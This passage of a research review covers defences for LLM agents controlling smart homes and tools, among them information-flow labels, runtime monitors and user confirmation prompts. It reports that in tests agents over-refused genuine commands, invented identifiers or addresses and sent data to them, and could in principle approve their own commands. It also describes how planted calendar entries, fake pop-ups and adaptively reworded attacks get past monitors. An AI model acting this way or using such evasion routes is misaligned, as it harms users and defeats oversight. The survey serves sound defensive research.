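CaMeL can also distinguish between entries in the same calendar. A policy could treat an event's description as trusted only if the user wrote it. The software usually can't identify the author until it has fetched the event, so CaMeL has to check the label while the plan is running.

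According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, the test that Progent's designers also used, while an undefended agent solved 84 per cent. None of the attacks CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded, but CaMeL processed and produced nearly three times as much text as the undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls the task performance "comparable".

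That result depended on o3, a strong reasoning model for its time. CaMeL completed 49 of 97 AgentDojo tasks when Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. Its policies blocked at least 17 of the other 48.

Nikolaou and colleagues' own system, CaMeLoT, adds a check of the whole plan before any of it runs. CaMeL's policies look at one call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "if the plan unlocks the door, it must lock it again later". CaMeLoT writes such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

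**AG**(unlock ⇒ **AF** lock)

This means that on every path through the plan, each unlocking is eventually followed by a locking. Software checks all the paths against the rule, and if one breaks it, the privileged model gets a description of the failure and can write a new plan. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans in one test, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had designed six of the seven to break kinds of rules that CaMeL doesn't handle.

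### FIDES: controlling what the planner sees

FIDES, the Microsoft design that Costa and colleagues describe, lets the model choose each step after seeing earlier results. It labels data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything that combines the two is untrusted:

T ⊔ U = U

Secrecy labels work similarly. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

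Under the strictest policy, a call that has consequences may run only if everything that influenced it was trusted. The model could therefore no longer operate a device after reading a stranger's invitation. To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planning model only their names, so the model can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents. A less strict policy could then allow an untrusted start time but require a trusted choice of device.

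The planner can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the hidden text in a fixed form. For the heating request, the question could be whether the user is coming home today, and the planner would use the "yes" or "no" to decide whether to schedule anything. A planted calendar entry then has at most one bit of influence over the decision. If the answer is a time of day to the nearest minute, the limit rises to log₂ 1,440, or about 10.5 bits, which is still too little to spell out an instruction. But one bit can be enough to do harm if the planner unlocks the back door after a "yes".

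Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The basic planner in the table puts every tool result straight into the model's context. The four columns on the right give the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Design | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, no policies | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
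| Basic planner with policies | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

(The attack counts leave out cases that Costa and colleagues judged AgentDojo to have scored wrongly.)

Hiding the text did not stop every attack, because the planner could still choose to open an untrusted variable. The policies stopped the rest. In Costa and colleagues' tests, FIDES completed about 50 per cent of tasks on average, 8 percentage points more than the basic planner with the same kind of policies. The basic planner with no protection completed 84 per cent. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the protected basic planner grew to 16 points, so some of the shortfall came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables.

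Costa and colleagues recorded zero successful attacks partly because they labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. Someone labelling fields in a real home has to guess where the attacks will come from. The tests also left out fixed-form answers, so they don't show how well restricting an answer to "yes" or "no" limits an attack in practice.

### When the next step depends on the text

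Suppose a heating engineer emails instructions for resetting the boiler, and the owner says, "Do what the engineer's email says." A plan written before anyone has read the email can't contain the right steps.

Every task in *AgentDyn* requires the agent to change its plan while working. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. DRIFT, which also starts with a plan but allows some changes, completed 30 per cent of tasks with GPT-4o, and 0.8 per cent of attacks against it succeeded. Li and colleagues count only 6 tasks that require a change of plan among AgentDojo's 97, which helps explain why CaMeL did so much better there. Costa and colleagues, using a broader definition, count about 20.

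CaMeL's score of zero probably overstates the problem for a home, where most requests are as simple as turning on a lamp. This is a guess, because neither set of tasks includes home devices.

One solution is to plan for many possible outcomes in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The privileged model writes a plan with branches for situations such as a pop-up covering the page. A quarantined model then looks at the screen and answers questions that determine which branch to take. The plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models without this protection.

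Planted content can still influence the choice of branch. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, a fake pop-up led the agent to an attacker's website by a route that the plan allowed. Similarly, if a heating plan has one branch for an empty house and another for an occupied one, a false calendar entry could trigger the wrong branch.

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, drop the fixed plan and restrict the values in each command. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads only the user's request and trusted account details. For each argument that could cause harm, it chooses which sources may supply the value. These can be the request, the user's records, or a source the user named whose identity the platform has verified. The agent then works freely, but ordinary code blocks any call with a restricted value that doesn't appear word for word in a permitted source. In the boiler example,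 the engineer's verified emails would be a permitted source. A stranger's email claiming to be from the engineer would not count as one, because it would carry the stranger's address.

With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, an agent defended by ROPE completed 36.7 per cent of tasks, compared with 46.7 per cent without a defence and 18.3 per cent with DRIFT. ROPE cut the attack success rate from 49.6 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Three of ROPE's five authors also worked on AgentDyn, so a test by another group would be useful. ROPE also relied on Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the agent, to choose the sources. With Gemini 3 Flash in that role, 5.8 per cent of attacks succeeded. Ma and colleagues cut this to zero by preventing the model from loosening the default rules, but the agent then completed at most 18.3 per cent of tasks with any of the cheaper models.

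ROPE's exact matching also causes a problem for the heating request. If a meeting ends at 17:30 and the journey home takes 40 minutes, the right start time is 18:10. That time does not appear in the calendar, so a strict source rule would block it. A developer would have to exempt start times from the rule and limit them to certain hours instead.

### When everything becomes untrusted

Labels can spread until an assistant is allowed to do little. In the FIDES tests, policies reduced the basic planner's completion rate on Slack tasks from 93.3 to 20.0 per cent, because one untrusted message in its context could block many later actions.

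Hiding outsiders' text from an agent slows the spread but can cause new mistakes. Ma and colleagues tested PFI, a defence that masks outside data, by asking an agent to send a user's login keys to Alice, whose address was in the inbox. The agent couldn't see the address, so it made one up and sent the keys there.

More precise tracking also helps. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies labels to the shell, a text interface through which agents run programs and handle files. It tracks which files a program actually opens and applies only their labels, rather than those of every file the program could open. It holds back changes to files until the program has finished, then asks for approval only if the changes break a policy. It must check network requests before sending them, because information can't be taken back once it has been sent.

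Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox (an enclosed environment for running programs) that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed office task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. In a separate test without approvals, none of 19 attacks succeeded, even when the researchers gave the attacker full control of the model's output after the injection.

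Flowsh stores labels with the files, so the labels last beyond one conversation. A home assistant would similarly need to store labels with its routines. If a routine takes its start time from a stranger's invitation, that time should still count as untrusted when the routine turns on the heating a month later.

Labels are also only as reliable as the software that first assigns them. Narisetty and colleagues note that nearly all these designs trust whatever the user enters, even hostile text that someone has tricked the user into pasting. A smart speaker could make a similar mistake by treating a voice on the television as its owner's.

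### When a permitted value does the harm

If the calendar is allowed to supply the start time, a start time of two in the morning would pass a source rule. An attacker could then waste fuel or wake the household without changing the device or the operation. Limits on hours, temperature and running time reduce the possible damage, but a plausible but wrong time would still pass.

Ma and colleagues examined all 51 attacks that got past ROPE in their main tests. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply, which recommended a hotel the attacker wanted to promote. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content to a permitted destination, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. In the other 7, the user had left a sensitive value to be filled in from text that an attacker could write. CaMeL likewise isn't designed to prevent attacks that only change what the assistant says.

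Stricter rules about sources also block legitimate requests. In one test without an attack, a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE blocked the payment because it could not distinguish the real number from a forged one. Such cases accounted for 83 of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE blocked a call. The user could supply the account number, or the electricity company could provide it through a verified channel, but then the assistant saves the user less work.

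Information can also leak without passing through a labelled value. CaMeL's designers showed that an attacker could learn private facts from whether a plan stopped with an error. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes this partly to Python, whose error handling and flexible data types make it hard to prove where information can flow.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these results, like the classifiers' good early scores, come from attacks that researchers wrote before the defence existed. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company whose tools are based on restricting actions, tested Progent's task permissions with an attack designed to make its rule-writing model grant extra rights. With a small open model, standard attacks succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time without Progent and 4.2 per cent with it. The tailored attack succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time, but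 it may have been weak, since its milder wording also seems to have made the agent less likely to obey. Progent reduced task completion under the standard attack from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent.

Ma and colleagues used software that repeatedly rewrites each attack to suit the defence. With the open model Qwen3-235B on AgentDyn, the rewriting raised the attacks' success rate against DRIFT from 7.1 to 28.5 per cent but made almost no difference against ROPE. DRIFT uses a language model to judge whether an unplanned action fits the user's request, so better wording can get a malicious action approved. ROPE's final check only compares a value with the permitted sources, so it will reject the name of the front door lock if that name isn't in one of them, however an attacker words an invitation.

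## Rules and monitors that judge each action before it runs

A *runtime monitor* is software that judges each proposed action while the agent is working, regardless of who suggested it. It can help when someone in the household asks for something dangerous, such as opening the nursery window wide, where tracking the source of text doesn't help.

### How a monitor reaches an answer

The monitor sits between the parser and the device controller and holds each tool call until it reaches a decision. It first reads the facts relevant to that kind of action, such as whether anyone is in the room. Then it either applies written rules or passes the call and the facts to a second language model. In addition to the action gate's three decisions (allow, ask and deny), some monitors can change a call, for example by adding a half-hour timer to a heater command. After a denial, the first model usually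 receives the reason and can propose another action, which the monitor also checks.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions and a response. In this form, a household rule about heaters in empty rooms could read:

```
rule @heater_in_empty_room
trigger
    turn_on_device
check
    is_heater
    !someone_in_room
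enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The software evaluates this rule just before any `turn_on_device` call runs. The exclamation mark means "not", and the rule takes effect only if both conditions hold. Each condition is a short, separately written function that returns true or false. The response, `user_inspection`, pauses the agent until the user approves or refuses, so an owner who wants to warm the house before coming home can approve the action.

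AgentSpec has three other responses. `stop` ends the task, `invoke_action` runs an action chosen by the rule's author, and `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule it broke and lets it plan again. A change in the home's state can also trigger a rule, so a second rule could turn the heater off if everyone later leaves the room.

The weak point is the function `is_heater`. If the registry lists the fan heater's socket as a light, the function returns false and the heater starts. If the socket measures power, a rule triggered by a change of state could cut the supply when a device listed as a light starts drawing 2,000 watts.

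Wang and colleagues tested their rules on SafeAgentBench, a set of simulated household tasks. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79 per cent of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With 12 hand-written rules it carried out none, and its completion rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. Checking the conditions took about a millisecond. One rule, which lets the agent pour liquid only onto listed objects such as houseplants, covered 96 of the 250 dangerous cases.

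### Fixed rules in Home Assistant

The free software library mesa-core is a small example for real homes. Its developer describes it in *Mesa-core*, a post on Home Assistant's community forum. The software that connects an agent to the home sends mesa-core a device and an action, and gets back an answer with a reason. Each device has one of four modes: act freely, ask first, read only or never. By default, the agent can control lights freely, locks and alarm panels are off limits, and the agent must ask before acting on anything else. Owners can add finer rules, such as a limit on speaker volume after 10 pm. If several rules apply, the most restrictive one wins.

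The developer reports that a connector using mesa-core blocked every action on off-limits devices in a test, while connectors without it blocked 10 to 16 per cent. One would expect a perfect score when the software only has to look a device up in a list. The post doesn't report how many harmless requests the library interrupted, and the "Everything else asks first" rule could mean a lot of questions in a home with blinds, fans and a robot vacuum. The defaults are still a sensible place to start, and an owner can understand them without reading code.

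### Rules that learn from mistakes

AgentSpec did not repeat its perfect score on household hazards in a later test. In *AutoSpec*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied expert-written AgentSpec rules to 100 household runs they had recorded on the same benchmark, with a newer model controlling the robot. The rules flagged only 17 of the 52 dangerous runs (32.7 per cent) and none of the safe ones. The two teams may have defined dangerous runs differently, which could explain part of the gap. But the AgentSpec team had also written its rules from descriptions of the hazards in its own test, and a rule can only catch hazards its author thought of.

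AutoSpec revises existing rules using past runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It collects the dangers the rules missed and the false alarms they raised. It then uses inductive logic programming to search for the smallest combination of known conditions that holds for the missed dangers but not for the false alarms. Based on the result, it tries adding a condition, adding an exception, dropping a condition or adding another rule. It keeps the best version and repeats the process. For example, if the heater rule kept interrupting the frost protection in an empty hall, AutoSpec could add an exception for rooms below 5 °C.

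After five rounds, the household rules flagged 49 of the 52 dangerous runs and 4 of the 48 safe ones. A language model that had seen ten labelled examples flagged 48 dangerous runs and 9 safe ones. Ma and colleagues say they measured this on runs not used to learn the rules, but the counts add up to all 100 runs in the collection, so the household result probably includes runs that shaped the rules. A separate test that held back 30 per cent of the tasks is a better guide. In that test, the rules caught 88.9 per cent of dangerous runs, and one alarm in five was false.

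The learned rules remain readable. Ten practitioners rated how easily they could correct each system, and gave AutoSpec 4.83 out of 5 and the language model 2.73. However, AutoSpec can only combine conditions that a programmer has supplied, between 16 and 24 for each type of agent. If none of them represents a curtain beside a heater, AutoSpec cannot learn a rule about it. A single household would also probably generate very few dangerous runs to learn from, so a manufacturer would have to pool records from many homes.

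### Predicting danger before it arrives

Some risks build up even though each step looks harmless. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) give the example of a household robot that turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. A rule against leaving the stove unattended for more than 10 minutes takes effect only when the 10 minutes are up, whereas ProbGuard is designed to intervene sooner.

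It describes the situation with a few yes-or-no facts: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is a state. From recorded runs, the software counts how often one state follows another and builds a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The estimated probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* is

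*P*(*j* | *i*) = (*n*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*n*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ)

where *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from *i* to *j*, *n*ᵢ is the number of all moves out of *i*, and *k*ᵢ is the number of moves out of *i* that are possible at all. Adding 1 keeps a possible but unrecorded move from getting a probability of zero. The software then calculates the chance that the robot will never reach the dangerous state. If the threshold is 0.9 and the chance is 0.86, it intervenes by stopping the robot or by adding a warning to the model's prompt.

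The table shows the results for simulated household tasks, in per cent, with GPT-4o mini controlling the robot.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6 | 59.4 |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2 | 49.0 |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4 | 41.1 |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2 | 20.3 |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6 | 10.4 |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.1 | 47.7 |

The figures in the first row add up to 100, so the researchers apparently counted a task as completed only if the run was safe. On that reading, the strictest stopping rule prevented 38 unsafe runs in every 100 but also lost 49 safe, completed ones. The warning prevented about 27 and lost about 12, a much better trade-off. In this example, a robot that stops in the hallway also leaves the stove on. A home would need something like AgentSpec's `invoke_action` to turn the stove off.

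Wang, Poskitt and colleagues don't report false alarms for household tasks. In their tests with a driving simulator, a threshold of 0.3 raised no alarms in safe situations, 0.5 raised them in 75 per cent and 0.7 in all of them. The household warning used a threshold of 0.9. They learned each household model from only 30 runs, but the formal guarantee they describe requires at least 530. The chain contains only the facts somebody chose to include, so its output would be the same if a toddler were standing beside the stove.

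### A second model as judge

A language model can judge an action without a list of conditions or a record of past runs. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested this with agents that operate a desktop computer. People labelled 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Gemini 3 Pro Preview matched these labels most often, at 79.9 per cent, compared with 63.3 per cent for GPT 5.1 and 60.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

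The judges did worst when the danger depended on what else was on the computer. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds other history. Deleting everything completes the task but also destroys records the user wanted to keep. A household equivalent would be someone asking for the coffee machine to be turned off and the agent turning off every socket in the kitchen, including the freezer's. On 58 actions from tasks of this kind, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was right half the time, and no judge was right more than 57 per cent of the time.

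Adding the best judge to a working agent made little difference. On 45 complete tasks, the agent alone finished 28 safely and 17 unsafely. With the judge, it finished 28 safely and 15 unsafely. The judge made one unsafe run safe and halted another unsafe run, but it also halted a run that had finished safely without it. The judge probably missed the same details as the agent. These models date from late 2025 and newer ones may do better, but a judge still can't account for a fan heater that isn't in its input.

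### When permitted commands combine

All these monitors can approve a command without any information about what it will set off. Suppose the owner has an automation that opens the ground-floor living room window when the room gets warmer than 28 °C. While everyone is out, the assistant turns on a device labelled "living room light" that is actually a fan heater. The room warms up, and the automation opens the window. The monitor approved the command for the "light" but never received the one for the window, because the automation software sent it directly to the window.

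*SmartIntent* (2026) cites earlier findings that home automations can conflict, behave unexpectedly and become hard to manage as their number grows. They can interfere with each other by controlling the same device, changing the same physical quantity, such as temperature, or using the same setting, such as the home's "away" mode.

Li, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *From Ideal to Real*, studied what happens when a language model operates devices in a home that already has automations. They simulated one room with seven devices, using outdoor weather records from 2018 to 2023. Every 30 simulated minutes, a model playing the resident received the time, the temperature, the humidity and the state of each device, and chose new settings. Every simulated minute, a checker tested ten rules, such as never running the heater and the air conditioner together. The home broke four rules without the model,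 all about temperature or humidity, and all ten with it. With the model, the rules it broke most often required the temperature and humidity to stay within limits and the window to be closed when everyone was away.

This is weak evidence about current assistants because the models, Vicuna and Llama 2, are small and old, and they simulated an unpredictable person instead of carrying out a user's requests. The instructions also used 0 to mean "off" for most devices but "open" for the window, so the models may have opened some windows by mistake. The study still shows that a home can mostly comply with its rules until a second source of commands is added.

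One remedy is to run the monitor on every device command, including those from automations. The monitor can also evaluate a command *c* together with *R*(*c*), the set of commands that *c* might set off, and return the strictest decision among them. For the fan heater, this works only if the software has a record that the socket can warm the room. Mesa-core lets owners record an automation's side effects, but someone must first notice those effects.

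*SHACR* (2026) describes a system that builds a map of an apartment's devices and automations, then uses a language model to explain conflicts and suggest repairs. It makes a repair only after the user has seen and approved it. The system can miss conflicts if an automation's description is wrong, and the model can be overconfident about borderline cases.

### Getting the rules right

Even simple household rules are easy to write incorrectly. In two of the ten rules Li and colleagues used, the wording doesn't match the formula. One rule's wording requires the humidifier to be on when the air is too humid, but its formula requires this when the air is too dry. The other's wording requires the heater to be off when the room is too warm *and* nobody is home, but its formula uses *or*. In a cold, empty house, only the formula would require the heater to be off.

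Language models can write rules from ordinary sentences, but they make mistakes. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for the household robot, it turned a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, even onto houseplants. Another of its rules did not flag heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, and consider translating sentences into rules the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. An owner who dictates a rule should therefore see examples of what it will block before it takes effect.

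### The verifier tax

After a monitor blocks a bad action, the agent still has to find a safe way to finish the user's task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do this. The study used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, with 50 airline tasks such as changing a booking and 115 retail tasks such as updating an order. The agents ran on two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI and GLM-4-9B. Another model played the customer.

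In the simplest design, the model's tool calls ran immediately. In a second design, the same model planned, acted and then verified each action, with up to three attempts per turn. A third design also gave the model the company's rules to use when verifying. Across 2,970 conversations, the researchers counted a violation if the agent acted before checking the customer's identity, made an irreversible change without the customer's approval, or used made-up information such as an invented customer number. The safe success rate is the share of all tasks that the agent completed without any violation.

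In the study, the verifier intercepted up to 94 per cent of forbidden actions, but the safe success rate stayed below 5 per cent in most settings. The table compares the first and third designs, in per cent.

| Domain and model | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, verifier with rules | Safe success, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-OSS-20B | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
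| Airline, GLM-4-9B | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| Retail, GPT-OSS-20B | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| Retail, GLM-4-9B | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, so the verifier did not cause the low rates. It barely changed overall success but clearly increased computation, since the designs with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

The 94 per cent figure comes from GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks and is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Sah and colleagues attribute about 94 per cent of that model's unsafe retail successes to made-up identifiers. In one conversation without a verifier, the customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up an invented "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test system accepted it. If the verifier had stopped nearly every forbidden action, few such successes should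 have remained when it was running. The interception rate probably covers only the kinds of violation the verifier could recognise. Ordinary code could catch many of the others by checking that each identifier had appeared earlier in the conversation or in a tool's result.

There is also little evidence on recovery. After the verifier rejected an action as unsafe, GPT-OSS-20B completed the task in 32 per cent of 25 airline cases and none of 3 retail cases. In one airline conversation where the system worked as intended, the verifier blocked a flight change, the agent asked for identification, and the customer got the new flight.

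Dantas and colleagues give the verifier tax their lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single study. Nobody appears to have repeated that study with the same set-up. The closest follow-up, *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), suggests the opposite. It used four checks written in ordinary code on airline tasks from τ²-bench, a later version of the test. One check looked up the booking and rejected cancellations that the airline's policy forbade, because the booking software would cancel any existing reservation. With GPT-4o mini, the checks raised task success from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a second set of runs gave almost the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, though the researchers did not repeat that test.

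A run counted as successful if it left the right records in the database, even if the agent never asked for identification, so these rates are not comparable with safe success rates. The improvement came almost entirely from the cancellation check, which was right all 161 times it blocked something. A baggage check was wrong in 40 of 42 cases. Extra checks brought no improvement on retail tasks, where the software already refused forbidden changes. Likewise, if a heater already refuses to run with the window open, a second copy of that rule adds little and could introduce a mistake.

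Most household requests are shorter than these conversations. If the monitor refuses to start a heater, there may be nothing left to do except tell the user why. The verifier tax matters more for a request with several steps, such as "get the house ready for our holiday", where one refusal could leave the heating off and the windows open.

### Why most alarms are false

How useful an alarm is depends heavily on how rare unsafe commands are. Suppose 1 command in 10,000 is unsafe, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of unsafe commands but also flags 1 per cent of safe ones. The share of its alarms that are right is

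*p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is the share of commands that are unsafe, *s* the share of unsafe commands it catches, and *f* the share of safe commands it flags. In a million commands, 100 are unsafe and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are right, or about 1 in 106.

A household that gives 50 commands a day would have one unsafe command every 200 days and a false alarm every other day. Catching every unsafe command would still leave almost all alarms false. If false alarms fell from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent of safe commands, nearly half the alarms would be correct.

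Applying the monitor to fewer commands may be easier. If 2 per cent of commands involve heaters, locks and other risky devices, and the unsafe command is among them, the monitor can check only those. Over 200 days, it would then raise about two false alarms instead of 100, and roughly a third of its alarms would be right.

Published tests usually contain a far higher share of unsafe tasks than a home does. More than half of AutoSpec's household runs were unsafe. If we assume that 1 task in 10,000 is unsafe in a home, and that AutoSpec's rules keep the same error rates there, only about 1 alarm in 900 would be correct. Generic rules can raise false alarms even more often. In *Formal runtime verification for tool-using LLM agents*, which *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites, they fired on 29.3 per cent of harmless runs.

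In *PromptShield Home*, high overall accuracy can hide a failure to act, because most situations call for no action and a program that never did anything would score 82 per cent. The language models tested refused too often, carried out few genuine commands and, in every configuration, failed to respond to a real fall.

### When the monitor is unsure or offline

Developers also have to decide what happens when the monitor can't give an answer. If one of the airline checks built by Reddy and colleagues crashes, the action goes ahead. Mesa-core instead blocks any action it can't verify. In the verifier tax study, the agent's last proposal ran even if the verifier had rejected it three times in a row, though this happened in only 28 conversations.

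No single fallback suits every device in a home when the monitor is unavailable. Blocking commands suits a heater better than a lamp, but blocking a command or turning a device off can also cause harm. *AgentAuditor* (2025) gives the example of an agent that switches off the climate control in freezing weather, which may cause the pipes to burst. A monitor that refused every heating command while its server was down could have the same effect. It is better to choose the fallback for each action in advance, by comparing the harm of doing it wrongly with the harm of failing to do it.

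Rules also need to handle missing sensor readings. The heater rule above contains the condition `!someone_in_room`. If the presence sensor stops working and the function returns false, the rule treats the room as empty and asks the user. If the condition were `room_is_empty` instead, the rule would respond to the same false value by letting the heater start without asking the user. Conditions therefore need a third value, "unknown", with its own response.

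Rules stored on a computer in the home keep working when the internet connection fails, but a judge on a company's servers becomes unreachable. If the connection drops after a heater has started, those servers can't deliver a warning or a command to stop. The monitor can prepare for this by allowing the heater to start only with a shutoff timer that runs on the heater itself.

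## Asking the user to confirm

When an action gate returns "ask", the user's reply should show that the right person is agreeing to the action now and knows exactly what it is. Each of these conditions can fail separately. A visitor can answer a question meant for the owner, the owner can say yes without realising which door the question is about, and permission given this morning to open a window may not cover opening it tonight.

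### A yes or a PIN in Google's design

Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for companies that connect their devices to Google Assistant, explains how a device maker can require confirmation. When someone asks Assistant to unlock a door, the process has five steps:

1. Assistant sends the unlock command to the lock maker's online service.
2. The service leaves the door locked and returns the error `challengeNeeded`, with the type `pinNeeded`.
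3. Assistant asks, "Can I have your security code?"
4. Assistant sends the whole command again with the code attached.
5. The service checks the code and either unlocks the door or has Assistant ask again. After too many wrong codes, it can send the user to the maker's app instead.

With the other type of challenge, `ackNeeded`, the user answers yes or no, and the repeated command then carries `"ack": true` instead of a code. Makers can decide case by case when to use a challenge. For example, a door might need one only when the owner's electronic key fob is not nearby.

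Google certifies a product only if it requires a PIN for certain actions, including unlocking a lock, disarming a security system, switching a camera on or off, and opening a door, garage, gate or window. The list protects against burglary and spying more than against fire, since it leaves out ovens and heaters. It also leaves out shutters like those in the Tel Aviv flat.

This design's main strength is that the maker's service does the checking after the model has finished, so the command fails if the model skips the question. But the service receives an acknowledgement only as "true", which doesn't show who answered or what Assistant asked. If a developer let the model fill in that field, the model could approve its own command. A PIN is harder to make up, but a model could copy one from an old conversation. Ordinary software should therefore fill in both fields and keep the PIN out of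 the model's prompt.

### Amazon's spoken codes

Alexa's code for unlocking a front door has four digits. According to Schlage's *What you need to know to use Amazon Alexa*, three wrong attempts turn off voice unlocking until someone enables it again in the Alexa app. A stranger would therefore have a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing the code, provided the owner hasn't chosen an obvious one such as 1-1-1-1. The bigger problem is that children and guests can overhear the owner saying the code aloud.

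Alexa apparently checks this code itself. In Amazon's documentation, the unlock message to the maker's service has no parameters, so the service has to rely on Alexa to ask for the code.

Amazon has a stronger check for voice skills. Amazon's *Add PIN Confirmation to Alexa Skills* explains that Amazon accepts a confidence level of 400 for unlocking a car, meaning that both a personal PIN and the speaker's voice match. Drivers who register a mobile number can also use a one-time password.

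| Answer | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Someone within earshot agreed to something | Who it was, and what they thought they were agreeing to |
| Spoken PIN | The speaker knew the code | Whether they had overheard it |
| PIN and matching voice | The speaker knew the code and sounded like its owner | Whether they knew the exact action |
| One-time password and voice ID | The speaker probably had the owner's phone, and nobody can reuse the code | Whether they knew the exact action |

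Amazon's example of a taxi booking shows why the last column matters. The skill tells the user the destination, price and journey time, and the user says yes. The skill then hands over to Alexa, which asks for the PIN and returns only the result, so the skill never needs to handle the PIN. But Alexa's question doesn't repeat the price, so a dishonest skill could quote five dollars and book a ride for fifty, even though the right person gave the correct PIN.

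### "Shall I continue?"

Suppose an owner's list of jobs includes "let the plumber in at three". At noon, the owner says, "Read me my jobs and make a start." The assistant reads out the first few, and the model outputs `unlock_door(device="front door")` three hours too early.

If the assistant now asks, "Shall I continue?", the owner will probably think it means reading the list. If the owner says yes, the door unlocks. If it asks, "Unlock the front door now?", the owner can answer, "No, not until three." The second question includes the operation, the device and the time, so a yes can hardly mean anything else.

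A model can word a confirmation question in different ways, whereas fixed software can only fill in a template, such as "Unlock the [device] now?", from the actual call. The software should then store the call, run exactly that call after a yes, and drop it if no answer comes within, say, 30 seconds. If any argument changes in the meantime, it should ask again. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) includes this among its design principles, citing evidence that the action a user approves can differ from the one an agent carries out.

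The template would still produce a harmless-sounding question for the fan heater listed as a light. Adding a fact from the device, such as how much power it drew last time, would help. Google's design allows something similar. In one example, a user asks only for the air conditioner to switch to heating, the maker's service supplies the target of 28 degrees, and Assistant includes that temperature in the question.

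Hossain and colleagues tested how much such details help. They had 80 volunteers approve or refuse requests from an agent doing office work, with 20 people using each of four kinds of prompt. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. In one case, the user had told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent asked to send a file containing the raw invoices.

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved (%) | Legitimate requests approved (%) | Median time (seconds) |
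|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| The exact arguments too | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps too | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. After adjustment, it was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The overall trend is clearer, but even with the best prompt, users approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also took half a minute to judge it, which is reasonable when paying an invoice but far too long when turning on a lamp.

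### Choosing when to ask

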